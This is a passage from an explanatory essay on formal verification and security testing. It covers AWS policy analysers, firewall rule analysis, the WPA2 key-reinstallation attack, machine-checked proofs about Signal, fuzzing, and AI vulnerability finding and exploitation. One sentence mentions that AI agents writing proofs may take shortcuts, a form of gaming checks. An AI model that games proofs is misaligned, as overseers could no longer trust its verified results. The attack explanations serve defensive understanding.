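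Another of the paper's examples contains a mistake that is harder to see. The policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if every value of the message's source is "mytopic". A message with no source satisfies this condition vacuously, so the queue is open to everybody.

In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It answered 99% of a random sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. But wildcards in file names make the general problem very hard, and Zelkova returns "unknown" if its solvers run out of time. Two standard solvers could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each star stands for any characters. (None does, because the first star in the second pattern can stand for the extra b and any text between it and the next b.) Backes and colleagues added their own solver for such cases.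 At that time, Zelkova could report that a policy was too permissive but did not show the user an offending request.

The analyst also has to define "outside". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS extracts the trusted accounts, networks and users from a policy and calls the policy public if it grants access beyond a small set of these. Internet addresses complicate this because a policy that trusts one office network may list thousands of addresses.

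A single policy may not determine whether a request is allowed. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user called Ace in account 111 who wants a photo stored in account 222. The photo's policy allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, so judging by that policy alone, he would be refused. But AWS lets him in if a policy in his own account allows the request, because account 111 has then delegated its access to him, and refuses him otherwise. Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how policies combine. Their model agreed with the real engine on all of about 1,500 test cases, and the tests also exposed two gaps in AWS's public documentation. Teams at AWS send this analyser about two million requests a week.

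### Proofs about the engine and about Cedar

These analyses assume that the engine, the program that decides each request, follows the published rules. AWS says its engine handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes a four-year project to replace the old engine with one written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The team proved that the new code meets its specification, along with 52 lemmas about the specification itself, such as that a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

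The specification had to match the old engine's behavior because customers relied on it. The team ran both engines side by side on live requests and found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. It went into service in 2024 and ran three times as fast. The guarantee still depends on about 1,500 lines of unproved statements about Java's libraries and on a Dafny-to-Java compiler that the team tested but did not verify.

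AWS publishes Cedar, a policy language that developers can use in their own applications. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) used Lean to prove properties of the language's design, for example that it refuses every request that no rule permits. Applications run a Rust implementation, which the developers tested against the Lean model on random inputs instead of proving that the two agree.

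The policy language is deliberately simple so that a solver can, in principle, always determine whether two policies permit the same requests. This took 75 milliseconds on average in the paper's examples. In one example, a developer of a to-do list application rewrites the rule that stops interns from creating lists. The solver finds that the old policy permitted an intern's request to see the lists he already owns, but the new one refuses it.

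*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance by referring to missing data. A "forbid" rule that fails this way does not block the access it was meant to prevent. Cedar's validator rejects rules that could cause most such errors, and Cutler and colleagues proved that it does this correctly, but it protects an application only if developers choose to run it and the application's data has the declared form.

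### Four claims about a permitted request

When a system permits a request, people tend to assume four different things:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The engine applied the policy correctly | Proofs and comparison tests |
| The policy means what its author intended | Solver queries that the author reviews |
| The identity is genuine | Passwords, keys and other login checks |
| The permitted party behaves well | None from the policy or the engine |

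It is hard to prove that an access policy matches its author's intention, because the intention is often not written down. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes a partial solution, AWS's Access Analyzer, which identifies who has access and lets the customer decide which findings are intended. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses AI agents to draft Cedar policies with guidance from a verifier, but a verifier can only check a draft against another precise statement of what the author wants.

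The first three claims can all be true in a *confused deputy* problem. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler on a commercial shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The system had checked the right program against the right policy, and the compiler contained no malicious code.

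With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user has one for the billing file. This protection works only if the compiler writes the output using the user's capability rather than its own. A narrower policy that let the compiler write to the statistics file and nothing else in the folder would also have helped.

Stolen credentials make the third claim false. The engine receives the same name, action and resource whether the account's owner or a thief sends the request, so a proof about the engine does not help distinguish them. A policy can require that requests also come from the university's network, which stops some thieves. A solver can work out everything a given account is allowed to do, so its owner can see how much damage a thief could cause and which rights to remove beforehand.

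Both cases also create a problem for the safety question of 1976, which an analyst asks after removing the subjects that the owner trusts from the matrix. Those subjects would have included Hardy's compiler and most employees whose passwords get stolen. A cautious analyst should therefore keep in the matrix any account that someone could steal and any program that acts on strangers' requests, even though the answer will then be "unsafe" more often.

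## Firewalls and encrypted connections

On a networked machine, the requests governed by an access policy arrive in packets, often from strangers. A *firewall* discards unwanted packets before other programs process them, and its rules are simple enough for a solver to analyse completely. Encryption protects the packets that get through. Proofs about encryption need more assumptions because they have to cover everything an attacker might do with those packets.

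### A firewall as a function

A packet has a *header*, which contains addresses and other delivery instructions, and a *payload*, the data it carries. A simple firewall is a function from headers to "accept" or "drop". For IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing schemes, it typically checks the source and destination addresses (32 bits each), the source and destination ports (16 bits each) and the protocol number (8 bits). The destination port identifies the program on the receiving computer that should get the packet. These 104 bits allow about 2 × 10^31 combinations. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 640 trillion years.

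Suppose a company's guest network uses all addresses that start with 10.1. The administrator wants to block guests, except those in one meeting room (10.1.7), who may use the web server on port 443. The firewall applies the first rule that matches and drops everything else:

| Rule | Source | Destination port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1.x.x | any | drop |
| 2 | 10.1.7.x | 443 | accept |
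| 3 | any | 443 | accept |

To check whether rule 2 ever applies, we ask a solver for a header that matches rule 2 but not rule 1:

source starts with 10.1.7 ∧ port = 443 ∧ ¬(source starts with 10.1)

None of the 2 × 10^31 headers satisfies this formula, so rule 2 never applies and the meeting room is blocked too. Swapping the first two rules fixes this.

Most firewalls also keep a table of open connections and accept packets that belong to those connections. Whether a packet is accepted then depends on earlier packets as well as its header. An analyst can treat "belongs to an open connection" as one more input bit, but must then trust the code that sets that bit.

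### Reachability across a network

A packet may pass through several firewalls, and routers may rewrite its header on the way. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown) models each device as a function T. If a packet with header h arrives at interface i, then T(h, i) is the set of all header and interface pairs with which the packet may leave. The set is empty if the device drops the packet.

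Their method applies these functions to whole sets of headers, written as strings of 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either bit. Here is an example with four-bit headers and a single path from computer A to computer B:

1. A may send any header, so the set is xxxx.
2. A firewall accepts only headers that start with 0, which leaves 0xxx.
3. A router changes the first bit to 1, which gives 1xxx.
4. A second firewall drops 11xx, which leaves 10xx.

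So B can receive exactly the headers 10xx from A. Reversing the steps shows that A sent them as 00xx. If the set of headers had become empty, no packet could have reached B by this path. The analyst repeats the calculation for every path and combines the results.

Kazemian and colleagues applied this method to Stanford University's backbone network. In less than ten minutes, their program found every loop in which packets could circulate, and it took 13 seconds to check whether one part of the network could reach another. *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to networks whose rules change while they are running. Batfish, an open-source tool from 2015, uses configuration files to calculate how routers will forward packets, so engineers can check a change before they install it. Cloud companies offer similar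 analysers for the virtual networks their customers rent. Without sending a packet, AWS's analyser shows whether one machine can reach another and, if not, which rule or setting blocks the connection.

These analyses cover only the network described in the configuration. They also usually assume that the payload doesn't affect what a device does. For a device that inspects payloads for signs of an attack, the "header" would have to include the entire packet.

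### Machine-checked analysis of Linux rules

An analyser can itself be wrong. In *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets*, Diekmann, Hupel and Carle (2016) ran an existing tool on the rules of a small network storage device that used iptables, then the standard Linux firewall. The tool reported that all addresses had the same access, although the device gave its local network more. It had misread the first rules, which limit how many packets of certain types may arrive per second.

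Linux supports so many conditions, with more in every release, that no tool can understand them all. Diekmann and colleagues therefore treat a condition as "unknown" if the tool doesn't understand it, and calculate two simpler rule sets:

- The permissive one treats unknown conditions as met in "accept" rules and unmet in "drop" rules. If it drops a packet, the real firewall does too.
- The strict one does the opposite. If it accepts a packet, the real firewall does too.

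On the storage device, the permissive rules drop every new connection to port 22, used for remote logins, so that port is closed regardless of the rate limits. The two rule sets give different results for a new connection from the local network to an open port, which is reasonable because the outcome depends on how many packets have arrived recently.

Diekmann and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that their simplifications are correct, so users have to trust only Isabelle and a short definition of how iptables filters packets. The definition leaves out rules that rewrite addresses. Diekmann's thesis, *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), presents the resulting program as the first fully machine-verified analysis tool for iptables. *Certifying Spoofing-Protection of Firewalls* (2016) adds a verified check that a firewall blocks packets with forged source addresses. This check matters for rules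 like the three above, which rely on genuine source addresses.

### What the rules leave open

Proving that only port 443 is open does not prove that the traffic on it is harmless. Web servers normally use this port, but any program can, including malware that sends out stolen files. An attacker can also send a malicious request to the web server, and its effect depends on the server's software.

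The firewall's own software may be faulty too. Diekmann and colleagues wrote in 2016 that such faults were comparatively rare, but attackers have since come to target firewalls often. In April 2024 Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers were taking over its firewalls by sending a malformed cookie, the text that identifies a web session. The firewall created a file with a name taken from the cookie, and a maintenance job later ran part of that name as a command with full administrator rights. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for signs of a break-in. Attackers had been getting in by combining a missing permission check with a memory error. On some older models without secure boot, they had also changed the start-up code so that their access survived restarts and software updates.

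Both attacks used the employees' remote-access service, which must accept packets from unknown senders. A perfect analysis of the firewall's rules would have shown that anyone could reach that service.

### Symbolic proofs of protocols

Encrypted connections are designed to stay secure even if an attacker controls every firewall and router between the two computers. The computers follow a *cryptographic protocol*, a set of rules for agreeing on keys and exchanging messages. Proofs about protocols usually assume an attacker who controls the network and can read, block, change and invent packets.

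In a *symbolic* proof, messages are expressions instead of bits, and the attacker can handle them only according to fixed rules. For example, an attacker who has the encrypted message enc(m, k) and the key k can obtain m. No rule lets the attacker obtain m from enc(m, k) without k, so the encryption is assumed to be perfect. Programs such as Tamarin and ProVerif can search for attacks, or prove that there are none, for any number of sessions. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (Arquint, Kishor and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used this method to analyse the designs of TLS (which protects web connections), payment cards, Signal and 5G.

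In one small example, Alice and Bob share a key and attach to each message a tag that only someone with the key can compute. Tamarin proves that, unless the attacker has the key, Alice or Bob must have sent every message that either of them accepts. An attacker can still record Alice's message "pay Carol £100" and deliver it to Bob ten times, or send it back to Alice as if Bob had written it. The theorem still holds in both cases, because Alice did once send that message. To prevent these attacks, protocols usually number their messages and include the sender's name.

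### Computational proofs and hardness assumptions

In a *computational* proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker may run any program that finishes in a feasible time. No one can prove outright that such an attacker fails, so the proof shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard.

A typical argument starts by supposing that an attacker's program breaks one of q sessions with probability ε. We write a second program that receives an instance of the hard problem, simulates q sessions for the attacker, and hides the instance in one of them at random. If the attacker breaks that session, the second program can solve the problem, so it succeeds with probability ε/q. With a million sessions, an attacker who succeeds one time in a thousand would give us a program that solves the problem one time in a billion.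 If no feasible program can do that, no such attacker exists.

Many protocols rely on a problem that comes from *Diffie–Hellman key exchange*. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly chooses 6 and sends the remainder of 5^6 divided by 23, which is 8. Bob secretly chooses 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15 divided by 23, which is 19. Alice then calculates 19^6 and Bob calculates 8^15. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees only 5, 23, 8 and 19. Finding the key from these is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on ordinary computers when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

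Nobody has proved that it is hard, either. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. Even proving that P differs from NP would not be enough, because the hard instances could be rare, and cryptography needs randomly chosen instances to be hard.

The main evidence for a hardness assumption is that many capable people have tried and failed to refute it. Sometimes they eventually succeed. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, was still a candidate in a US government competition for quantum-resistant encryption in July 2022, when two researchers in Belgium published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core. Large quantum computers would also break Diffie–Hellman, using an algorithm known since 1994. Although these protocols were not based on the exponential time hypothesis, its refutation shows that even a widely accepted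 hardness assumption can be false.

### The step missing from the WPA2 proof

A proof can also fail to protect users because the model leaves out something the protocol does. In 2005, Stanford researchers published a proof that the *four-way handshake* of WPA2, the Wi-Fi security standard, keeps its key secret and lets both sides confirm each other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt traffic.

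In the handshake, the third message makes a phone or laptop start using, or *install*, the new key, and the fourth confirms this to the access point. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The device has already installed the key and begins to number its encrypted packets 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. The access point gets no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
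3. The device installs the same key a second time and starts counting from 1 again.

WPA2 generates a string of bits, the *keystream*, from the key and the packet number, and encrypts a packet by flipping each bit of the text where the keystream has a 1. Two packets with the same key and number therefore use the same keystream. If the keystream is 1010, the text 0110 becomes 1100 and the text 0011 becomes 1001. An attacker who flips each bit of one encrypted packet where the other has a 1 gets 0101, because the keystream cancels out. Anyone who knows or guesses the first text can combine it with 0101 in the same way to get the second, 0011.

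The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem was true. But its model ended with both sides holding a secret key, and did not cover when a device installs the key or what happens to the packet numbers. Checking the devices' code against the standard would not have exposed the flaw, since the standard allowed the third message to be repeated and did not forbid reinstalling the key. The repair was to ignore requests to install a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a symbolic proof for the repaired protocol, using a model that included packet numbers and key installation.

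### From a protocol model to a large program

A protocol with a good proof still needs a program that follows it. Verifying only the part of the program that implements the protocol is not enough, because one careless line elsewhere could write the key to a log file. But production programs often have hundreds of thousands of lines, too many to verify by hand.

Arquint and colleagues propose a method called Diodon, which divides the program into a small *core* that implements the protocol and the remaining *application*. They treat the two parts differently:

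- For the core, people write specifications and a verifier proves that every message it sends or receives is one that the Tamarin model allows.
- For the application, an automatic analysis tracks where secrets can flow and checks that none affects anything the application sends, prints or stores.

The second check works because an attacker could have produced any output that does not depend on a secret. The model already covers an attacker who sends arbitrary messages, so the application adds nothing new. In Arquint and colleagues' example, the application contains a disabled line that would print the whole connection record, including the key. When they enable it, the analysis reports the leak.

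The analysis must also show that the application uses the core in the way its proof assumes, for instance that no other thread changes a message while the core is sending it.

Researchers tried Diodon on the AWS Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines that many AWS customers use. The agent contains a protocol for encrypted remote sessions. They proved that the session keys stay secret and that each completed session on one side matches exactly one session on the other, with the same key. The core was about 1% of the code and took less than three person-months to verify. The method assumes that the program has no undefined behaviour and no data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once without coordination. It also assumes that encryption is perfect, as the symbolic model does.

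### Signal's library at machine-code level

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about Signal that cover the compiled instructions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues examined libsignal, Signal's own implementation of its protocol, in *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The theorems are about a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) puts the code they cover at about 140,000 instructions for 64-bit Arm processors.

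The attacker in these proofs controls the network and Signal's servers, and may steal long-term keys or even everything one party's program has stored. To limit the damage, Signal changes keys for every message. In a simplified version, each key is the hash of the previous one, and the program deletes old keys. An attacker who steals the fifth key can calculate the sixth but not the fourth, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. This protection of earlier messages is called *forward secrecy*. From time to time, the two sides also mix in a fresh secret from a new key exchange. If the attacker doesn't interfere with that exchange, the secret stays unknown to them and later messages are safe again, a property called *post-compromise security*.

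Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, along with the authenticity of messages and the secrecy of the opening handshake. Most of these results are computational and consider attackers with conventional computers. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret even if someone records it today and later attacks it with a quantum computer. Signal recently added a component that should let conversations recover from a theft even against a quantum attacker, but according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net community, 2026), the proof shows only that the new design is no weaker than the old one.

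Five people did the proof work in four weeks and wrote none of the proof by hand. AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, of which 18,000 are specifications and definitions and 8,000 describe how the processor's instructions behave. AI models, including Gemini and Claude, helped write the specifications, and human experts reviewed all the specifications. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends additional tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI, partly because AI agents may take shortcuts like those in the xv6 project.

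To test its specifications, the team put two old bugs back into copies of the program. According to Antipov, one made the program save an insecure session state and the other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. The agents proved that each copy violated a security theorem. This is better evidence than failing to prove the copies secure, since agents can also fail to prove true statements. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the code, but it found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier published analysis of Signal's key-changing scheme.

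According to the anoni.net community, DeepMind also claims that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a comparable, widely deployed protocol before, by any method. The AWS agent makes this doubtful, depending on what counts as comparable, and Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented a framework for verifying protocols in Arm and RISC-V machine code. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, which is easier to defend.

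### What Signal's users still have to trust

The theorems assume that the underlying cryptographic functions, such as encryption and hashing, meet their specifications. A fault in one of these functions, in the library libcrux, has already caused decryption failures in Signal. The Lean proofs about Microsoft's cryptographic code show that it is possible to prove that such functions meet their specifications. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that these proofs are complete for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. However, that code belongs to a different library, and the proofs do not show that the standards themselves are secure, which again depends on hardness assumptions.

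The proofs also leave out the code that generates keys. If the keys were predictable, an attacker could calculate them and read everything. The proofs don't cover side channels, group chats or the phone apps as a whole either. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but Antipov cites a study that found differences between its web version and libsignal, so the results do not automatically apply to WhatsApp.

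Another assumption is that both parties already have each other's genuine identity keys. *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026) explains that, in practice, the app asks Signal's server for a contact's key. A compromised server could supply the attacker's key instead, and the app would encrypt the messages for the attacker. Symbolic Software (2026) modelled an attacker who replaces both parties' identity keys in this way. All six of the properties it tested, which covered the secrecy and authenticity of three messages, failed.

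Users can prevent this by comparing a "safety number" in person or over another channel they trust. Few people are likely to bother, so in 2026 Signal introduced an automatic check, in which three independent auditors monitor the system that publishes the keys. The new proofs do not cover this check. They also assume that each party uses only one device, although real accounts can have several. Antipov notes that an attacker can link an extra device to a protected chat without breaking the cryptography.

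## Penetration testing and fuzzing compared with proof

The proofs about Signal leave out most of the phone app, and nobody has proved anything about most of the other software people use. The main evidence about the security of such systems comes from people who have tried to break them. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time. Unlike a proof, it examines the real system, including its settings, passwords and sometimes staff, but it covers only what the testers try.

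### How a penetration test works

Suppose an online shop hires two testers for ten days.

1. The shop and the testers agree on the scope in writing. The testers may attack the website, but not the payment provider, which is another company, and they must not take the site offline. Without this agreement, they could be committing a crime.
2. In the *reconnaissance* stage, they list the shop's public addresses, find out which programs run there and open two customer accounts.
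3. They form hypotheses about flaws. The first customer's invoice is on a page whose address ends in `invoice?id=1041`. Perhaps the server checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor.
4. They try it. Logged in as the second customer, they ask for invoice 1041 and get it. They then look for the same mistake on other pages, such as the one for delivery addresses.
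5. They write a report that explains how to reproduce and repair each flaw, and lists what they tried without success.

Testers have worked this way since the 1970s, when the System Development Corporation used its "flaw hypothesis" method on operating systems.

### What success and failure show

Testers who get in have proved that a flaw exists. If they log in to an online shop as one customer and can open another customer's invoice, they have found a counterexample to the claim that customers can see only their own invoices. The shop can repeat the attack to confirm the flaw.

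If the testers don't get in, the result shows only that these two people, with this access and these tools, found no way in within ten days. It is stronger evidence of security if the testers are skilled and had the source code, but it still doesn't cover the payment provider, an attacker with a year to spend, or a flaw that the shop introduces the following week.

Testing can prove that a flaw is absent when there are few enough cases to try them all. A computer can test a function whose only input is one byte on all 256 possible values, but almost no real program has so few possible inputs.

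A theorem about a shop's web server would cover every request, but it wouldn't reveal that the administrator's password is "admin", which a tester would probably guess within minutes. So even a system with good proofs needs testing, especially where the proofs rely on assumptions about how people set it up.

### How a fuzzer recognises a failure

Fuzzing automates attempts to break a program. Most modern fuzzers randomly alter an input, run the program on it, and keep the altered input to alter again if it made the program run code that no earlier input had reached. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has done this for open-source projects since 2016.

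A fuzzer also needs an *oracle*, a way to recognise that a run went wrong. Crashes are easy to recognise, but the shop's server doesn't crash when it sends an invoice to the wrong customer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, because the program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. The company tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Donaldson, who moved from formal verification to fuzzing, regards the oracle problem as the link between the two fields, both of which require somebody to state what the program should do.

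A crash can also be a false alarm. Fuzzers usually call a library through a harness, and a badly written harness may call it in a way that no real program would. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes a crash that occurs only inside the harness as "at best an academic curiosity". FuzzingBrain's developers therefore require two independent reproductions before reporting anything. For the first, they run the crashing input through the harness several times and drop it unless every run fails at the same place in the code.

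### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Suppose each random input makes a program fail with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. A million clean runs give a bound of three in a million.

This is useful if future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker's inputs don't. Consider a back door of two lines, where x is a 64-bit number supplied by the user:

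```
if (x == 0x7A31C09E54D2B86F)
    grant_access();
```

Someone who reads the code needs only one trial to find the right value of x. Random testing has to search 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible values, so 10^12 trials have a probability of about 5 × 10^−8 of finding it. At a billion trials per second, those trials take about 17 minutes, while trying every value would take about 585 years.

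Better tools can also find this value. A SAT solver derives it from the comparison. Some fuzzers split the comparison into eight one-byte comparisons, so that each correct byte leads to new code. They can then find the bytes one at a time, in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 trials.

Neither trick helps if the program compares a good hash of x with a stored value, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash. The back door in xz had similar protection. It obeyed only commands signed with the attacker's private key, so a penetration tester without the key could have attacked the login service for years without finding it. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. An attempt to prove that the compiled program obeys only authorised users would have failed, because the proof must cover every possible message, including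 those signed with the attacker's key.

### Estimating what the testers missed

Marcel Böhme suggested in 2018 that fuzzing resembles the search for new species. If an ecologist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. Similarly, if a fuzzer has tried n inputs and f paths through the program have come up exactly once, the probability that the next input takes a new path is about f/n. With 40 such paths after ten million inputs, the probability is about four in a million. If no input has crashed the program yet, a crash would also be something new, so the probability that the next input causes one should be no higher than that.

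This calculation assumes that the fuzzer always chooses inputs in the same way. Fuzzers that learn from earlier runs change how they choose inputs and get better at reaching some bugs. Böhme and two colleagues showed in 2021 that the simple estimates can greatly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers, and they proposed corrections. Even a corrected estimate applies to the fuzzer's next input, which may have little in common with an attacker's.

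Another way to estimate the total number of flaws is to hire a second team and compare results. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first team has then found a third of the flaws that the second team found. If the teams worked independently and all flaws were equally easy to find, this would suggest that the first team found about a third of all flaws. There would then be about 60, of which the teams have found 30. But some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

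Different testers and methods often find different flaws. Austin and Williams (2011) compared manual penetration testing, automated penetration testing and automatic code analysis on electronic health record systems, and found that each revealed largely different flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and estimated that a second party independently found 15–20% of them within a year. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 vulnerabilities that their finders had kept secret estimated the rate at only 5.7% a year. The rates probably differ partly because vulnerabilities worth keeping secret are harder to find. At any of these rates, a clean report from one team is weak evidence that the next team will also find nothing.

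### AI testers

AI has made it much cheaper to run another penetration test. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In CyberGym's main task, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to build an input that triggers it, so we can't conclude that models would find 85% of unknown flaws.

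In the six months to October 2026, Anthropic's models searched important open-source projects and produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. On a public page that tracks the programme, Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, so 29,000 is not a count of real flaws. In November the company lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated one another. The "true positive rate" on the same page also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, so multiplying it by the number of candidates would overstate the number of distinct flaws.

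Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before the details are public. Once the details appear, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had recorded the finding by the stated date.

Models have also become better at turning a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, it produced working attacks 181 times. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The Firefox experiment doesn't show whether models got better at finding flaws, because they already had the flaws when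 it began.

### A clean test and a stronger tester

Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. With one run per entry point, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused at least a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases. Many of these projects had been through years of fuzzing.

A simple calculation shows how much the strength of the tester matters. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a program has a serious flaw, and a tester would find it with probability d if it exists. After a clean test, the chance that the flaw exists is

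(1 − d) / (2 − d)

With d = 0.2, this is 44%, so we have learned very little from the test. With d = 0.85, it is 13%. Nobody knows d for a real program. We can estimate it by planting bugs and counting how many the tester finds, although planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones.

A clean report from 2025 still accurately records what one tester found, but it is weaker evidence about today's attackers, who have better tools than the tester had. Reports should therefore give the date, the AI model used and the amount of effort, and owners should repeat the test when a much stronger model appears. A theorem about all inputs doesn't age this way, because no attacker can find an input that violates it while its assumptions hold. A better attacker can still look harder for a false assumption, and the owner needs a new proof whenever the program changes.

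### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem published a way to get such theorems from fuzz tests that already existed. A fuzz test states what the program should do, namely process the input without crashing, and then checks this for some inputs. The new theorems state the same for every input under 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each test, the project went through four steps:

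1. Compile the library and its harness into one RISC-V program, in which memory errors and failed checks cause a crash.
2. Convert the fuzz test into a theorem about the program's instructions.
3. Have Claude write a proof and let Rocq check it.
4. If there was a bug, have Claude repair the code.

Developers didn't have to write a new specification, which is often the hardest part of verification. But the theorem covers only what the harness exercises, so if the harness uses too little of a library, as in the earlier example of the library that hands out data in chunks, the proof leaves the same gap as the fuzz test.

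According to EconoTimes, the proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof took more than 180 lines per instruction, but it established far more.

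The project uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is unusually direct evidence about what fuzzing misses, because the fuzzers had used the same entry points and checked for the same failures. The comparison is imperfect, though. Fuzzers favour short inputs, which run faster, so some of the bugs may need long inputs that the fuzzers rarely tried. Claude also had to study the code closely to write the proofs, so it might have found some of the bugs without proving anything.

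The model behind the theorems is simpler than most real computers. It has one thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux, and each program is *statically linked*, with all the library code it uses in a single file. The theorems don't cover faults that involve several threads, libraries loaded at run time or misbehaving hardware. Claude had to change the code of some targets before it could prove anything about them, and users are protected only after they install the changed version. It could not complete proofs for some other targets, so 239 is not a success rate.

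For two programs, the project proved more than the absence of crashes. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. The other shows that a new interpreter for part of the Python language, which Claude wrote in Rust, follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. The second proof assumes that this description is correct, so the researchers checked it against CPython using more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, roughly 850, were known edge cases.

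### Programs as people run them

Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V, and normally load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, at run time. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a smaller C library.

Leip explains that the usual combination, glibc on x86, is much harder. Before a simple C program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One of the functions called, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions and four jumps in musl. On the processor Leip's team chose, glibc uses a version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, written by hand for speed.

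The security companies Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and published a proof about a complete x86 program on 30 October. The proof covers memory allocation, input and output, and glibc's start-up code. The program is statically linked and single-threaded, so it differs somewhat from the software people usually run. But this is a lot of progress for six weeks, and the gap may close soon.

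### The Rust standard library

A proof effort that finds no bugs is informative too. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, but some code has to do things the compiler can't check, and programmers must mark it `unsafe`. Nearly all Rust programs rely on the standard library, which has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 that use unsafe code internally. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation has run an open contest with cash rewards for verifying parts of the library. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports what the contestants and organisers achieved.

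Most of the proofs come from Kani, a tool for bounded checking. A Kani harness resembles a unit test, except that it calls the function with variables that stand for all possible values. If a loop could run for more passes than Kani checks, Kani reports a failure, so a function can't pass because the tool stopped too early. People wrote 725 harnesses in sixteen months. A new tool, Autoharness, then generated 16,748 more.

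| Result for Autoharness | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kani verified the function | 11,970 | 35% |
| Kani failed to verify it | 4,778 | 14% |
| Autoharness skipped it | 17,207 | 51% |

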